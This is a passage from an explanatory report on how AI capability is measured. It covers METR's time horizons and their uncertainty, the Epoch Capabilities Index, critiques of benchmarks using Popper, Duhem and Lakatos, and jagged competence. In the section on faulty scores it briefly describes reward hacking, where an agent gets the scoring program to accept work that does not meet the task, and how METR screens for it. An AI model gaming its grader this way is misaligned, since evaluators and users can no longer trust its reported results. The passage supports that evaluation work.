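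The last column shows that brittleness within the test tasks already lowers a time horizon. It lowers the 80% horizon by a factor of about four and the 50% horizon by a factor of about two and a half. The 80% horizon is therefore more relevant to anyone worried about brittle failures.

### The figures and their margins of error

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the original paper, puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes in early 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with METR's original estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026)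 that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

The individual horizons are much less certain than such figures suggest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra explains that the tests contained few very long tasks and that the human times for many of those were guesses. When METR enlarged the test set in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Faisal notes that most human times in the November set are also estimates.

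*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed much more. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, those tasks would appear shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

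Changing the tasks has affected the doubling time more than any of these adjustments. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated time horizon of a late-2023 GPT-4 model fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR concluded that the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and that it needed to define more clearly which kinds of task it wants to sample.

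Correcting a curve-fitting mistake lowered METR's estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction had less effect on older models, because the tests still contained plenty of tasks that those models could not do. These corrections are all far too small to cancel the rise from about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but they are good reasons not to rely on the exact length of any one model's horizon.

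### What METR does about faulty scores

To guard against contamination, METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them only through services that do not retain the data. It also looks for reward hacking, in which an agent gets the scoring program to accept work that doesn't meet the task's requirements. Language models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

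Faulty tasks can distort a time horizon in either direction, since impossible tasks make models look worse and easily cheated ones make them look better. In the January 2026 revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, usually because the description was confusing, the scoring had an error or the task was easy to cheat. A similar check might have caught the unsolvable river crossings that Apple's puzzle study counted as failures.

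These precautions make it more likely that a success is genuine, but they don't test whether the model would succeed on an altered version of the task. METR writes its tasks to be clear and complete so that they are fair to both people and machines. Agents are therefore unlikely to encounter a false tool description or a missing instruction, the kind of fault that lowered agents' scores in *AgentPerturb*. Running a task six times doesn't test for this either, because the wording is the same each time.

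### Why half the time, and what about 99%?

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on whether the user checks the output. A reader's comment under *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post on Marcus's newsletter, considers a system that completes 16-hour tasks half the time. According to the comment, a researcher who can keep the good results and throw away the rest may find it transformative. The same system would be a disaster for a company that sends the output straight to customers, because that use requires a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

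METR also publishes 80% horizons and finds that they follow a very similar trend. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred has a faulty answer key, even a perfect model can't score above 99%. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates, which is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

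A model can also succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its unreliability therefore came from differences between tasks of similar length. This is better for users than even odds on every task if they can learn which tasks the model handles, but they can't learn that from a task's length.

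That variation creates a dispute about what an 80% horizon means. Under one definition, it is the length at which a model has an 80% chance of solving a task of average difficulty for that length. Under the other, it is the length at which the model has an 80% chance of solving a randomly chosen task, so unusually hard tasks count too. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, argues that METR roughly calculates the first and that its 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude. Barry, who wrote METR's note on modelling assumptions, agreed that the second definition is the right one, but Barry's analysis gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The 80% figure is the better one for judging brittleness, but it is harder to determine.

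### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A time horizon requires human timings, which most benchmarks don't have. The ECI avoids the need for them by comparing models' scores across tests. Its main difficulty is that a score of 70% on an easy test may represent less ability than 20% on a hard one, and that few models have taken every test. Epoch AI's solution, adapted from the statistics of school examinations, is to estimate the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together:

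score of model m on benchmark k = 1 / (1 + exp(−aₖ(Cₘ − Dₖ))).

Here Cₘ is the model's capability, Dₖ is the benchmark's difficulty, and aₖ is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The size of a unit is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the scale by giving two reference models fixed capability values.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 120 and a hard one 150, both with a = 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 scores 73% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 scores 95% and 50%. The second model is ahead by 22 points on the easy test and 38 on the hard one, but the index gives a single difference of 20 units. The index can also compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results connect their tests. It can therefore cover years in which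 older benchmarks became too easy to be useful.

The index offers partial protection against inflated scores. If one benchmark leaks and every model gains equally, the program will mostly treat the benchmark as easier and leave the capability estimates nearly unchanged. If one developer trains a model on one benchmark, the model's other scores will dilute the effect. But if newer models have an unfair advantage on most of the tests at once, the program can't distinguish this from greater capability. The index doesn't correct for brittleness either. An altered version of a benchmark could enter as another, harder test, but models that do well on ordinary tests and unexpectedly badly on altered ones would fit the formula poorly, because it gives each model a single capability number, which can't show uneven performance.

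Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has a true interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. People nevertheless use the ECI to measure the speed of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found Anthropic's progress on the ECI to be about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. If Lewis is right, this means that Anthropic's models are gaining index points about twice as fast, and the claim that they are improving twice as fast at anything else needs further argument.

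### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Soon after the time-horizon graph appeared in 2025, Marcus and Davis argued that the time a task takes people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine, and that succeeding half the time is a low standard. Earlier failures offer some support for the first objection. For example, GPT-4o could not draw a stage with a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, although a person could describe or sketch one in minutes.

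METR answers the first objection with data. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that, in the original study, the time a task takes people strongly predicted whether models succeeded. Models completed almost all of the tasks that take people less than four minutes and fewer than 10% of those that take more than about four hours. This is a good answer for self-contained software tasks, but it doesn't extend to every kind of task. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In other fields, it has found exponential growth similar to that in software, at very different absolute levels.

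The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have long argued, more broadly, that a benchmark may accurately measure something other than the ability people care about. A model that passes the bar exam has demonstrated legal knowledge, for example, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. On this view, a test can overstate how useful a model is even if it is free of contamination and scored without error.

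METR's own results support part of this criticism, since agents did worse on "messier" (less structured) tasks. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half. But Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier tasks, so the graph's upward trend did not come only from the tidy ones.

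Scoring by people also produces lower results than scoring by a program. SWE-bench uses real problems from open-source software projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes a set of tests. Human maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions because of poor code quality or departures from the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If reviewers rejected half of the invented model's successes at every length, its 50% horizon would fall from 64 minutes to just under four. That drop would overstate the loss of ability, because maintainers also turn down changes written by people, and fixing code that works but is untidy may take much less time than writing it from scratch.

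The November 2026 update included tasks that no program can score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, but staff considered none of them useful. In another, models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) quotes METR's ratings of the evaluation designs, which rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work. There are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects that establishing a trend on them will remain hard.

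### Evidence from inside companies

The most direct test of the criticism is how models do on work that somebody needed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two that rank highest on its index, the ECI. A high ECI score therefore does not guarantee work of that standard, though the result depends on one organisation's pass mark and doesn't show how close the models came.

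OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents, working without human help, completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. The 46% success rate implies that their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is somewhere around two to four hours. That is at most about a tenth of the working week that recent models reach on METR's tasks, although the models and the ways of measuring length may differ.

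The gap between projected horizons and those for real work looks larger at a stricter success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real work tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The estimates were about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons projected from the models' ECI scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them.

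Naam's data are strong evidence that a benchmark horizon is a poor estimate of how long a task an employee can safely hand over. The exact ratios are less reliable, because the longer horizons are projections from another index and any error in the conversion affects the comparison. Another objection is that some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible. If 10% of the invented model's tasks were impossible, it would have to solve 89% of the others to succeed on 80% overall, which would cut its 80% horizon from 11 minutes to under five. If 20% were impossible, it would have to solve all the others, so no task would be short enough for it to reach 80% overall.

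METR and companies may also measure task length differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project could finish it much faster. If companies record how long their experienced staff would take, the same work will appear shorter in their data than in METR's, and the model's horizon will look shorter too.

Differences of this kind could exaggerate the gap between tests and real work, but a fixed exaggeration would not make the gap grow. Naam finds that the gap roughly tripled between June and October 2026, because horizons inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly than the projected horizons did. This finding is the most serious challenge to the benchmark trends, but it covers only a few months and compares OpenAI's records with projected horizons instead of measured ones. To confirm it, METR or the companies would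 need to test successive models on both the benchmark tasks and a fixed sample of real work, with the same people setting the times for both.

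## Can isolated failures refute a claim about a trend?

A single failure refutes the claim that AI models always succeed at some kind of task, but not the claim that their average performance is rising, because an average can rise while models keep failing at particular tasks. To undermine the trend, critics need evidence that the rise is smaller or absent on the tasks that matter, which requires measurements from more than one date.

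### Universal claims and averages

A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. The philosopher Karl Popper based an account of science on this asymmetry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of unicorns. Finding one would prove that they exist, but failing to see one in a particular place doesn't prove that there are none anywhere.

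Both sides of the argument about AI make universal claims. One is that reasoning models ignore irrelevant details, which o1-preview refuted when it took 10% off today's prices because they had been lower a year earlier. Another is that no language model can follow an explicit rule through a large puzzle. A small model refuted this claim by completing a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi without an error, even though it had help from a voting system.

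"Language models can never reason" is a universal claim too. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple define logical reasoning as a process of using logical steps to reach a novel goal. The computer-checked proofs that OpenAI's models produced for open problems in 2026 seem to meet this definition. The proofs don't directly refute the Apple team's hypothesis, which concerned the models of 2024. A critic could also object that the definition is about the process and a proof is only its result, but would then have to specify what a reasoner would have done differently.

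Most claims worth arguing about allow for some failures. If "models reason reliably" means that they are right 99% of the time, then about one failure in a hundred questions is expected. Refuting the claim requires counting failures on questions that nobody picked for their difficulty. A model that is right 99% of the time would fail five or more of 100 such questions only about once in 300 tests, so five failures would be good evidence against the claim.

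A claim about an average is even harder to refute with examples. If a model goes from solving 40 of 100 tasks to solving 90, a critic can still publish ten failures. Five of those may even be tasks the model used to solve, if it gained 55 others. For the same reason, a higher average doesn't prove that any particular failure has been fixed, so rising average scores did not refute the reversal curse.

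### How much should one chosen failure count?

The answer depends on how someone found the failure. Suppose that a reader considers only two possibilities, equally likely at first: a strong model that fails 1% of ordinary questions, and a weak one that fails 20%. By Bayes' rule,

odds that it is weak, after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | weak) / P(evidence | strong).

The final fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a tester draws one question at random and the model fails it, the ratio is 0.20/0.01 = 20, and the probability that the model is weak rises from 50% to 95%. If a critic instead makes n attempts and publishes a failure, the evidence is that at least one of the n attempts failed. A model that fails a fraction f of questions will do this with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

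| Attempts behind one published failure | Chance of a failure, strong model | Chance of a failure, weak model | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 20 | 95% |
| 20 | 18% | 99% | 5.4 | 84% |
| 200 | 87% | almost 100% | 1.2 | 54% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 50% |

People who see a screenshot of a failure seldom know how many prompts the critic tried. If the critic tried 200, the screenshot should barely change their minds about the trend.

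A random sample can even reverse the conclusion. Suppose that a tester draws 100 questions at random and the model fails three. The likelihood ratio is

(0.20/0.01)³ × (0.80/0.99)⁹⁷ ≈ 1/119,000,

which is overwhelming evidence that the model is strong. Someone who published the three failures without the 97 successes would give the opposite impression. In this example, six failures or fewer favour the strong model, and seven or more favour the weak one.

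The exact figures hold only if there are just two possible failure rates and the questions are independent. A single error is still good evidence of weakness if a strong model would be very unlikely to make that kind of error even once in 200 attempts.

A single failure refutes the universal claim that a model never fails, even if it was picked from a thousand attempts, because a model that never fails would not have failed in any of them. Likewise, a company that shows only its best proofs still refutes the claim that AI can never produce such proofs, however many attempts it made.

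Researchers can overgeneralize even if they don't look for the worst examples. Długosz and colleagues point to the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", which Clark described in 1973. It consists of treating the particular words or sentences in an experiment as if they were the whole of the language. Apple's altered set had 5,000 questions, but they came from only 100 templates. The variance of a model's average score on them is roughly

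σ²/100 + τ²/5,000,

where σ measures how much the templates differ in difficulty and τ the scatter of answers within a template. Filling in each template more times shrinks only the second term. To support a conclusion about grade-school problems in general, Apple would have needed more templates.

### Which assumption failed?

Popper (1959) did not think a single counterexample was enough to refute a theory in practice. He wrote in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". In his view, scientists should treat a theory as falsified only when they have found a reproducible effect that contradicts it and the description of that effect has itself survived tests.

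The reversal curse meets this standard, since two teams found it independently and it persisted across changes in wording, model size and amount of data. The effect of irrelevant sentences has been less consistent. It almost vanished in one later test but persisted in another.

A failed prediction proves that at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, but, as the physicist Pierre Duhem wrote in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and Foucault's experiment found that it travels more slowly. Duhem argued that this refuted Newton's system as a whole but not necessarily the idea that light consists of projectiles, because Newton's assumptions about the forces acting on them could have been wrong instead.

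An AI test has the same structure. Let H be the claim that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, and let A₁ to Aₙ be everything else that the tester takes for granted. The prediction is then

if H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, the model succeeds.

When the model fails, H may be false, or any of the other assumptions may be. The tester assumes, among other things, that the problem has a solution, that the answer key is right, that the wording is clear, that the model has room to answer and that it will attempt the problem. Each of these has been false in some published test. For example, some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and Claude 4.6 Opus refused to answer scrambled problems.

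Small doubts about the assumptions add up. Suppose a tester is 90% sure of each of five assumptions, independently. The probability that all five hold is then only 59%. If the tester initially thought it 50% likely that the model had the ability, a failure should lower that to 29%. With 99% confidence in each assumption, the same failure should lower it to 5%. A study that has checked its questions on people therefore deserves much more weight than one that has not.

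Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the patient apart, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can examine each wheel separately. AI researchers are often closer to the watchmaker, because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one condition at a time. The comparison is imperfect because every check depends on its own assumptions. When researchers use one language model to audit the questions used to test another, for example, they assume that the auditor can recognise an ambiguous sentence.

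Duhem was writing about physics, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended his argument to all our beliefs. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) rejected the idea that each meaningful statement translates into statements about immediate experience. On Quine's view, we test our beliefs against experience as a group, so we can keep any one of them if we change enough of the others. An enthusiast can therefore go on believing that models reason, and a critic that they only imitate, whatever the models get right or wrong. Keeping a belief this way isn't always sensible, and other philosophers have proposed ways to judge when it is.

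### Competence and performance

Almost every AI test rests on the assumption that its conditions let the model do what it is able to do. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew a related distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" or loses track of a long sentence with several nested clauses still knows the grammar, but has limited memory and attention.

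Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines, mainly with image classifiers in mind. Developmental psychologists already apply it to infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall.

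Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees might fail to learn spoken English only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone thinks such a test makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

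Language models' failures include both kinds. Phi-2 resembles the infants, because its performance no longer dropped on altered word problems once it could use a computer for the arithmetic. The reversal curse is more like Nim. GPT-3 could answer the reversed question when the fact was in its prompt, but not when it had learned the fact in only one order.

Firestone recommends putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, and adapting the task to each. Putting machine limits on people in the Tower of Hanoi would mean having them dictate all 255 moves for eight disks and counting one slip as complete failure. Many people who understand the puzzle would presumably fail. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", a related bias of scoring machines or animals against an inflated idea of human ability. Apple's ideal reasoner, who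 never gets a renamed problem wrong after solving the original, is arguably an example.

The distinction between performance and competence also limits what high scores can show. A person and a machine can perform equally well even if one worked out the answers and the other memorized them. Benchmarks and the trends built from them record performance, so someone who excuses every failure as a lapse in performance can't treat every high score as proof of competence. An ability that the model fails to use is also of little help to a user who needs a right answer.

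### Explanations that make new predictions

Anyone can blame a failure on the test conditions, so we need a way to distinguish good explanations from excuses. Popper proposed that scientists may add an assumption to rescue a theory only if it makes the theory more testable.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought Popper underestimated how stubbornly scientists hold on to theories, often with good reason. When Newton published his theory of gravity, it couldn't properly account for the motion of the moon, but nobody gave it up for that reason. Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, says that theories are "born refuted and die refuted". Scientists protect the core of a theory by revising secondary assumptions. In a healthy research programme, these revisions lead to surprising predictions that come true, such as the prediction that Halley's comet would return in 72 years. In a degenerating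 one, researchers only invent explanations for facts they already know.

Several explanations from the AI dispute have made predictions that researchers could check.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 lost points on altered problems because of arithmetic slips | The loss will disappear if a computer does the arithmetic | It disappeared |
| Added sentences misled models because they were ambiguous | Clearly irrelevant sentences will do little harm | True of GPT-4o and two Claude models, but Llama-3.3-70B still lost 17 points |
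| Models failed disk puzzles because the answers were too long | Asking for a few moves at a time will help | Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at about eight disks |
| High GSM8K scores come from memorized questions | Scores will fall on new questions of equal difficulty | They fell by more than chance for 17 of 63 models, but not for the strongest |
| The next model will fix it | Nothing, until someone names a task and a date | |

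Scott Alexander's bet on image models was a good prediction by this standard because it specified the prompts and the deadline three years ahead. Gary Marcus's forecast that failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 also has a date, but is much less risky because even rare failures could satisfy it.

Lakatos also held that "there is no refutation without a better theory". That is too strict for AI, since a well-documented failure is useful even if nobody can explain it. But critics of the trend do need another explanation of why scores rise, and it has to predict something that ordinary progress would not. If growing contamination were the whole explanation, for instance, scores on fresh questions would stay flat.

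### Constant and growing penalties

Popper accepted that trends exist but denied that they are laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a trend itself needs an explanation and cannot support an unconditional prediction. For example, if METR's time horizons had kept doubling every seven months, the original rate, they would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to about three hours in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and the bottom of its margin of error was above five. Treating the seven-month doubling as a law would have produced a wrong prediction because progress was faster, not because models failed at something.

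Three findings could undermine the record of past progress: that the test tasks were unrepresentative and models improved much less on other work, that score inflation grew over time, or that the rise disappears on fresh tasks. To show any of these, critics would have to compare the change in reported scores with the change under better conditions.

Suppose that reported scores rise from 40 to 90, and that realistic conditions would lower them by some penalty.

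| Penalty under realistic conditions | Earlier score | Later score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| 10 points at both dates | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| One success in five at both dates | 32 | 72 | 40 |
| Growing from 0 to 40 points | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Shrinking from 20 to 5 points | 20 | 85 | 65 |

As with the overfitting gap, the gain depends on how much the penalty changes between the two dates. A study of only the later models can't measure that change. Even a small penalty would matter if it were new and growing quickly.

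Whether a penalty counts as constant also depends on the scale. If a 10-point penalty lowers scores of 40% and 90% to 30% and 80%, the gain is still 50 points, but the odds of success rise by a factor of 9.3 instead of 13.5. And if benchmark scores have no true interval scale, as Lewis argues, an unchanged gain in points doesn't show how much the models improved.

With time horizons, a constant penalty amounts to a delay. If the horizon doubles every d months and realistic conditions divide it by k, the realistic horizon reaches any given length later by

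d × log₂ k months.

An eightfold cut is three doublings. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues found, one doubling every 3.6 months, that is a delay of about 11 months. At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be 21 months, so a fixed penalty means a shorter delay when progress is faster. Measurement errors can be converted into months of progress in the same way. The largest systematic error in human task times that ErnestScribbler considered shifts horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is a little over four months of progress at the faster rate.

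A growing penalty changes the slope. If the penalty doubles every year, realistic horizons double about every five months instead of every 3.6. They would stay flat only if the penalty also doubled every 3.6 months, growing tenfold in a year.

### The critics' best case

Critics can accept this arithmetic and still have a serious argument. Failures that look isolated may share a cause that average scores hide. Many uses need near-perfect reliability, which an average doesn't measure. And nobody has established that the penalty is constant.

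The most likely shared cause is that developers train models most heavily on tasks a computer can grade. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

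A benchmark's mix of tasks could make a trend misleading even if every score were accurate. Suppose that models improve from 40% to 95% on tasks that a computer can mark, and from 30% to 35% on tasks that need judgement. If computer-marked tasks make up 90% of a benchmark, the average score rises from 39% to 89%. In a job where they make up only 30% of the work, the average rises from 33% to 53%. The critics would then be right that the benchmark had overstated progress on that job, though the average for the job would still have risen by 20 points.

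The evidence supports a weaker version of this argument. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations improved over the previous year, so there has been some progress on judgement. Ease of marking also doesn't explain every weakness. In the OpenAI data that Udinmwen describes, agents failed most of the complex coding tasks for inference, even though a computer can test much of that kind of code. The failures in perturbation studies also have several causes, such as unusual tokens and the order of words in the training text.

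The argument about reliability is sound for users who can't check the output. For everyone else, the required success rate depends on the cost of checking. Suppose that a job takes a person h minutes, that checking the model's attempt takes c minutes and catches every mistake, and that the person redoes the job after a failure. Trying the model first saves time on average if

c + (1 − p)h < h, which means p > c/h,

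where p is the model's success rate. If a two-hour job takes ten minutes to check, a success rate of 9% is enough. Lewis makes a related point about scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero would be transformative. An average trend therefore says little about usefulness unless we also know how hard the output is to check.

Some evidence supports the assumption of a constant penalty. The penalty for new photographs was slightly smaller for the later image-recognition programs than for the older ones. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost only about a point more to typing errors than the older GPT-4o. But two models are a weak basis for a trend, and few studies have tested several generations of models with the same perturbation.

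The best evidence of a growing penalty is Naam's comparison of projected horizons with real work. For 1 September 2026, he projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models, which is 133 times his central estimate for real tasks at OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. A constant ratio of 177 would mean a delay of about 27 months at METR's current rate, which would make many forecasts wrong but leave the rate of improvement unchanged.

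More importantly, Naam's gap for OpenAI roughly tripled between June and October 2026. If OpenAI's real horizons lengthened at all, the projected ones must have more than tripled in about four months. At METR's measured rate, horizons grow only about 2.2-fold in that time. Some of the widening therefore probably comes from his conversion of index scores into horizons, or from one unusually large jump between models. A real increase in the penalty could explain the rest.

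## How uneven is AI competence, and is it becoming more even?

AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but in March 2026 the best model on one test of reading analogue clocks got only about half right. These results show jagged competence, which means doing well on some tasks and poorly on others that people find no harder. Several well-known gaps narrowed quickly in 2026, but researchers have not yet compared successive models on enough kinds of task to tell whether competence as a whole is becoming more even.

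### An experiment with consultants

The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in September 2023, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 plus some training in writing prompts.

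About half of the consultants did 18 tasks to develop an idea for a new shoe, such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The rest had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. Their spreadsheet seemed complete, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
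|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average grade out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand task: average grade for the argument | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI also completed 12.2% more of the work and were 25.1% faster. On the brand task, AI made them less accurate but more persuasive. Graders, who did not know the right answer, gave higher marks to consultants with AI, even among those whose recommendation was wrong. Training appeared to reduce accuracy, although the difference between the AI groups with and without training could be due to chance.

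Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it does harm a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it. Their results are good evidence that such tasks exist and that experienced people don't reliably notice when they have moved from one side to the other. But the researchers tried the tasks on GPT-4 beforehand and adjusted them until they fell on the intended side, and they meant only one task to lie outside the frontier. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how much of a consultant's work GPT-4 would have made worse, just as we can't use a failure chosen by a critic to estimate how often a model fails.

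Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, began using the term "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. O'Toole (2026) recounts in *Phrase*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that within minutes Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, pointed out its resemblance to the earlier phrase, and Karpathy replied that he might have come across it. Karpathy's post, *Jagged Intelligence*, gives examples including a model that counted two r's in "barrier" and models that could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped. Metz (2026) reports in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, a New York Times article, that Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities are "highly correlated" and improve together as they grow up.

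### Measuring unevenness against people

Karpathy's idea depends on comparing models with people. Suppose a model scores 80% on two tests. People average 95% on the first, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 40% on the second, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The model is three standard deviations below the human average on the first test and two above it on the second, so its pattern of ability is very unlike a person's even though its two scores are identical. A model that scored 95% and 40% would match the human averages exactly, despite its uneven scores.

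Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn this comparison into a measure. The team, at Google DeepMind, first chooses a set of tasks. These could represent mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or the work that people actually give to AI. For each task i, the researchers convert the model's score x into

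zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation of human scores. They set any value above a limit, such as 3, to that limit, and do the same below −3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The list of z-values is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index is their standard deviation,

J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ),

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average z-value. J is zero if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. It therefore measures unevenness and not ability, since a model that was equally bad at everything would also score zero.

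Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models on the AIME mathematics contest, marked out of 15, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The last row of the table adds a model that gets everything right.

| | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
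| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-values. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because Gemini improved much more at the visual puzzles than at mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer this as an illustration of the method, and it is not evidence that AI in general is becoming more even.

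Scores on the mathematics test also had little room to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scored 13.20 out of 15, so the next model's z-value could be only about 0.5 higher, however good it was at mathematics. When the strongest skill has reached the top of its test, almost any progress elsewhere will make the profile look smoother. Limiting z-values to 3 has the same effect. If a model's true z-values went from 3 and 1 to 6 and 3, its abilities would have moved further apart, but J would fall from 1 to 0 because both values would be counted as 3.

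J also depends on which people the model is compared with. People who take the AIME are unusually good at mathematics, and Morris and colleagues treat them as experts. If the model were compared with ordinary adults instead, its advantage in mathematics would be far larger, and so would J. The index uses a model's average score on each task, so it can't detect unevenness within a task. A model with a low J could still solve a word problem but fail when the same problem includes an irrelevant remark about small kiwis.

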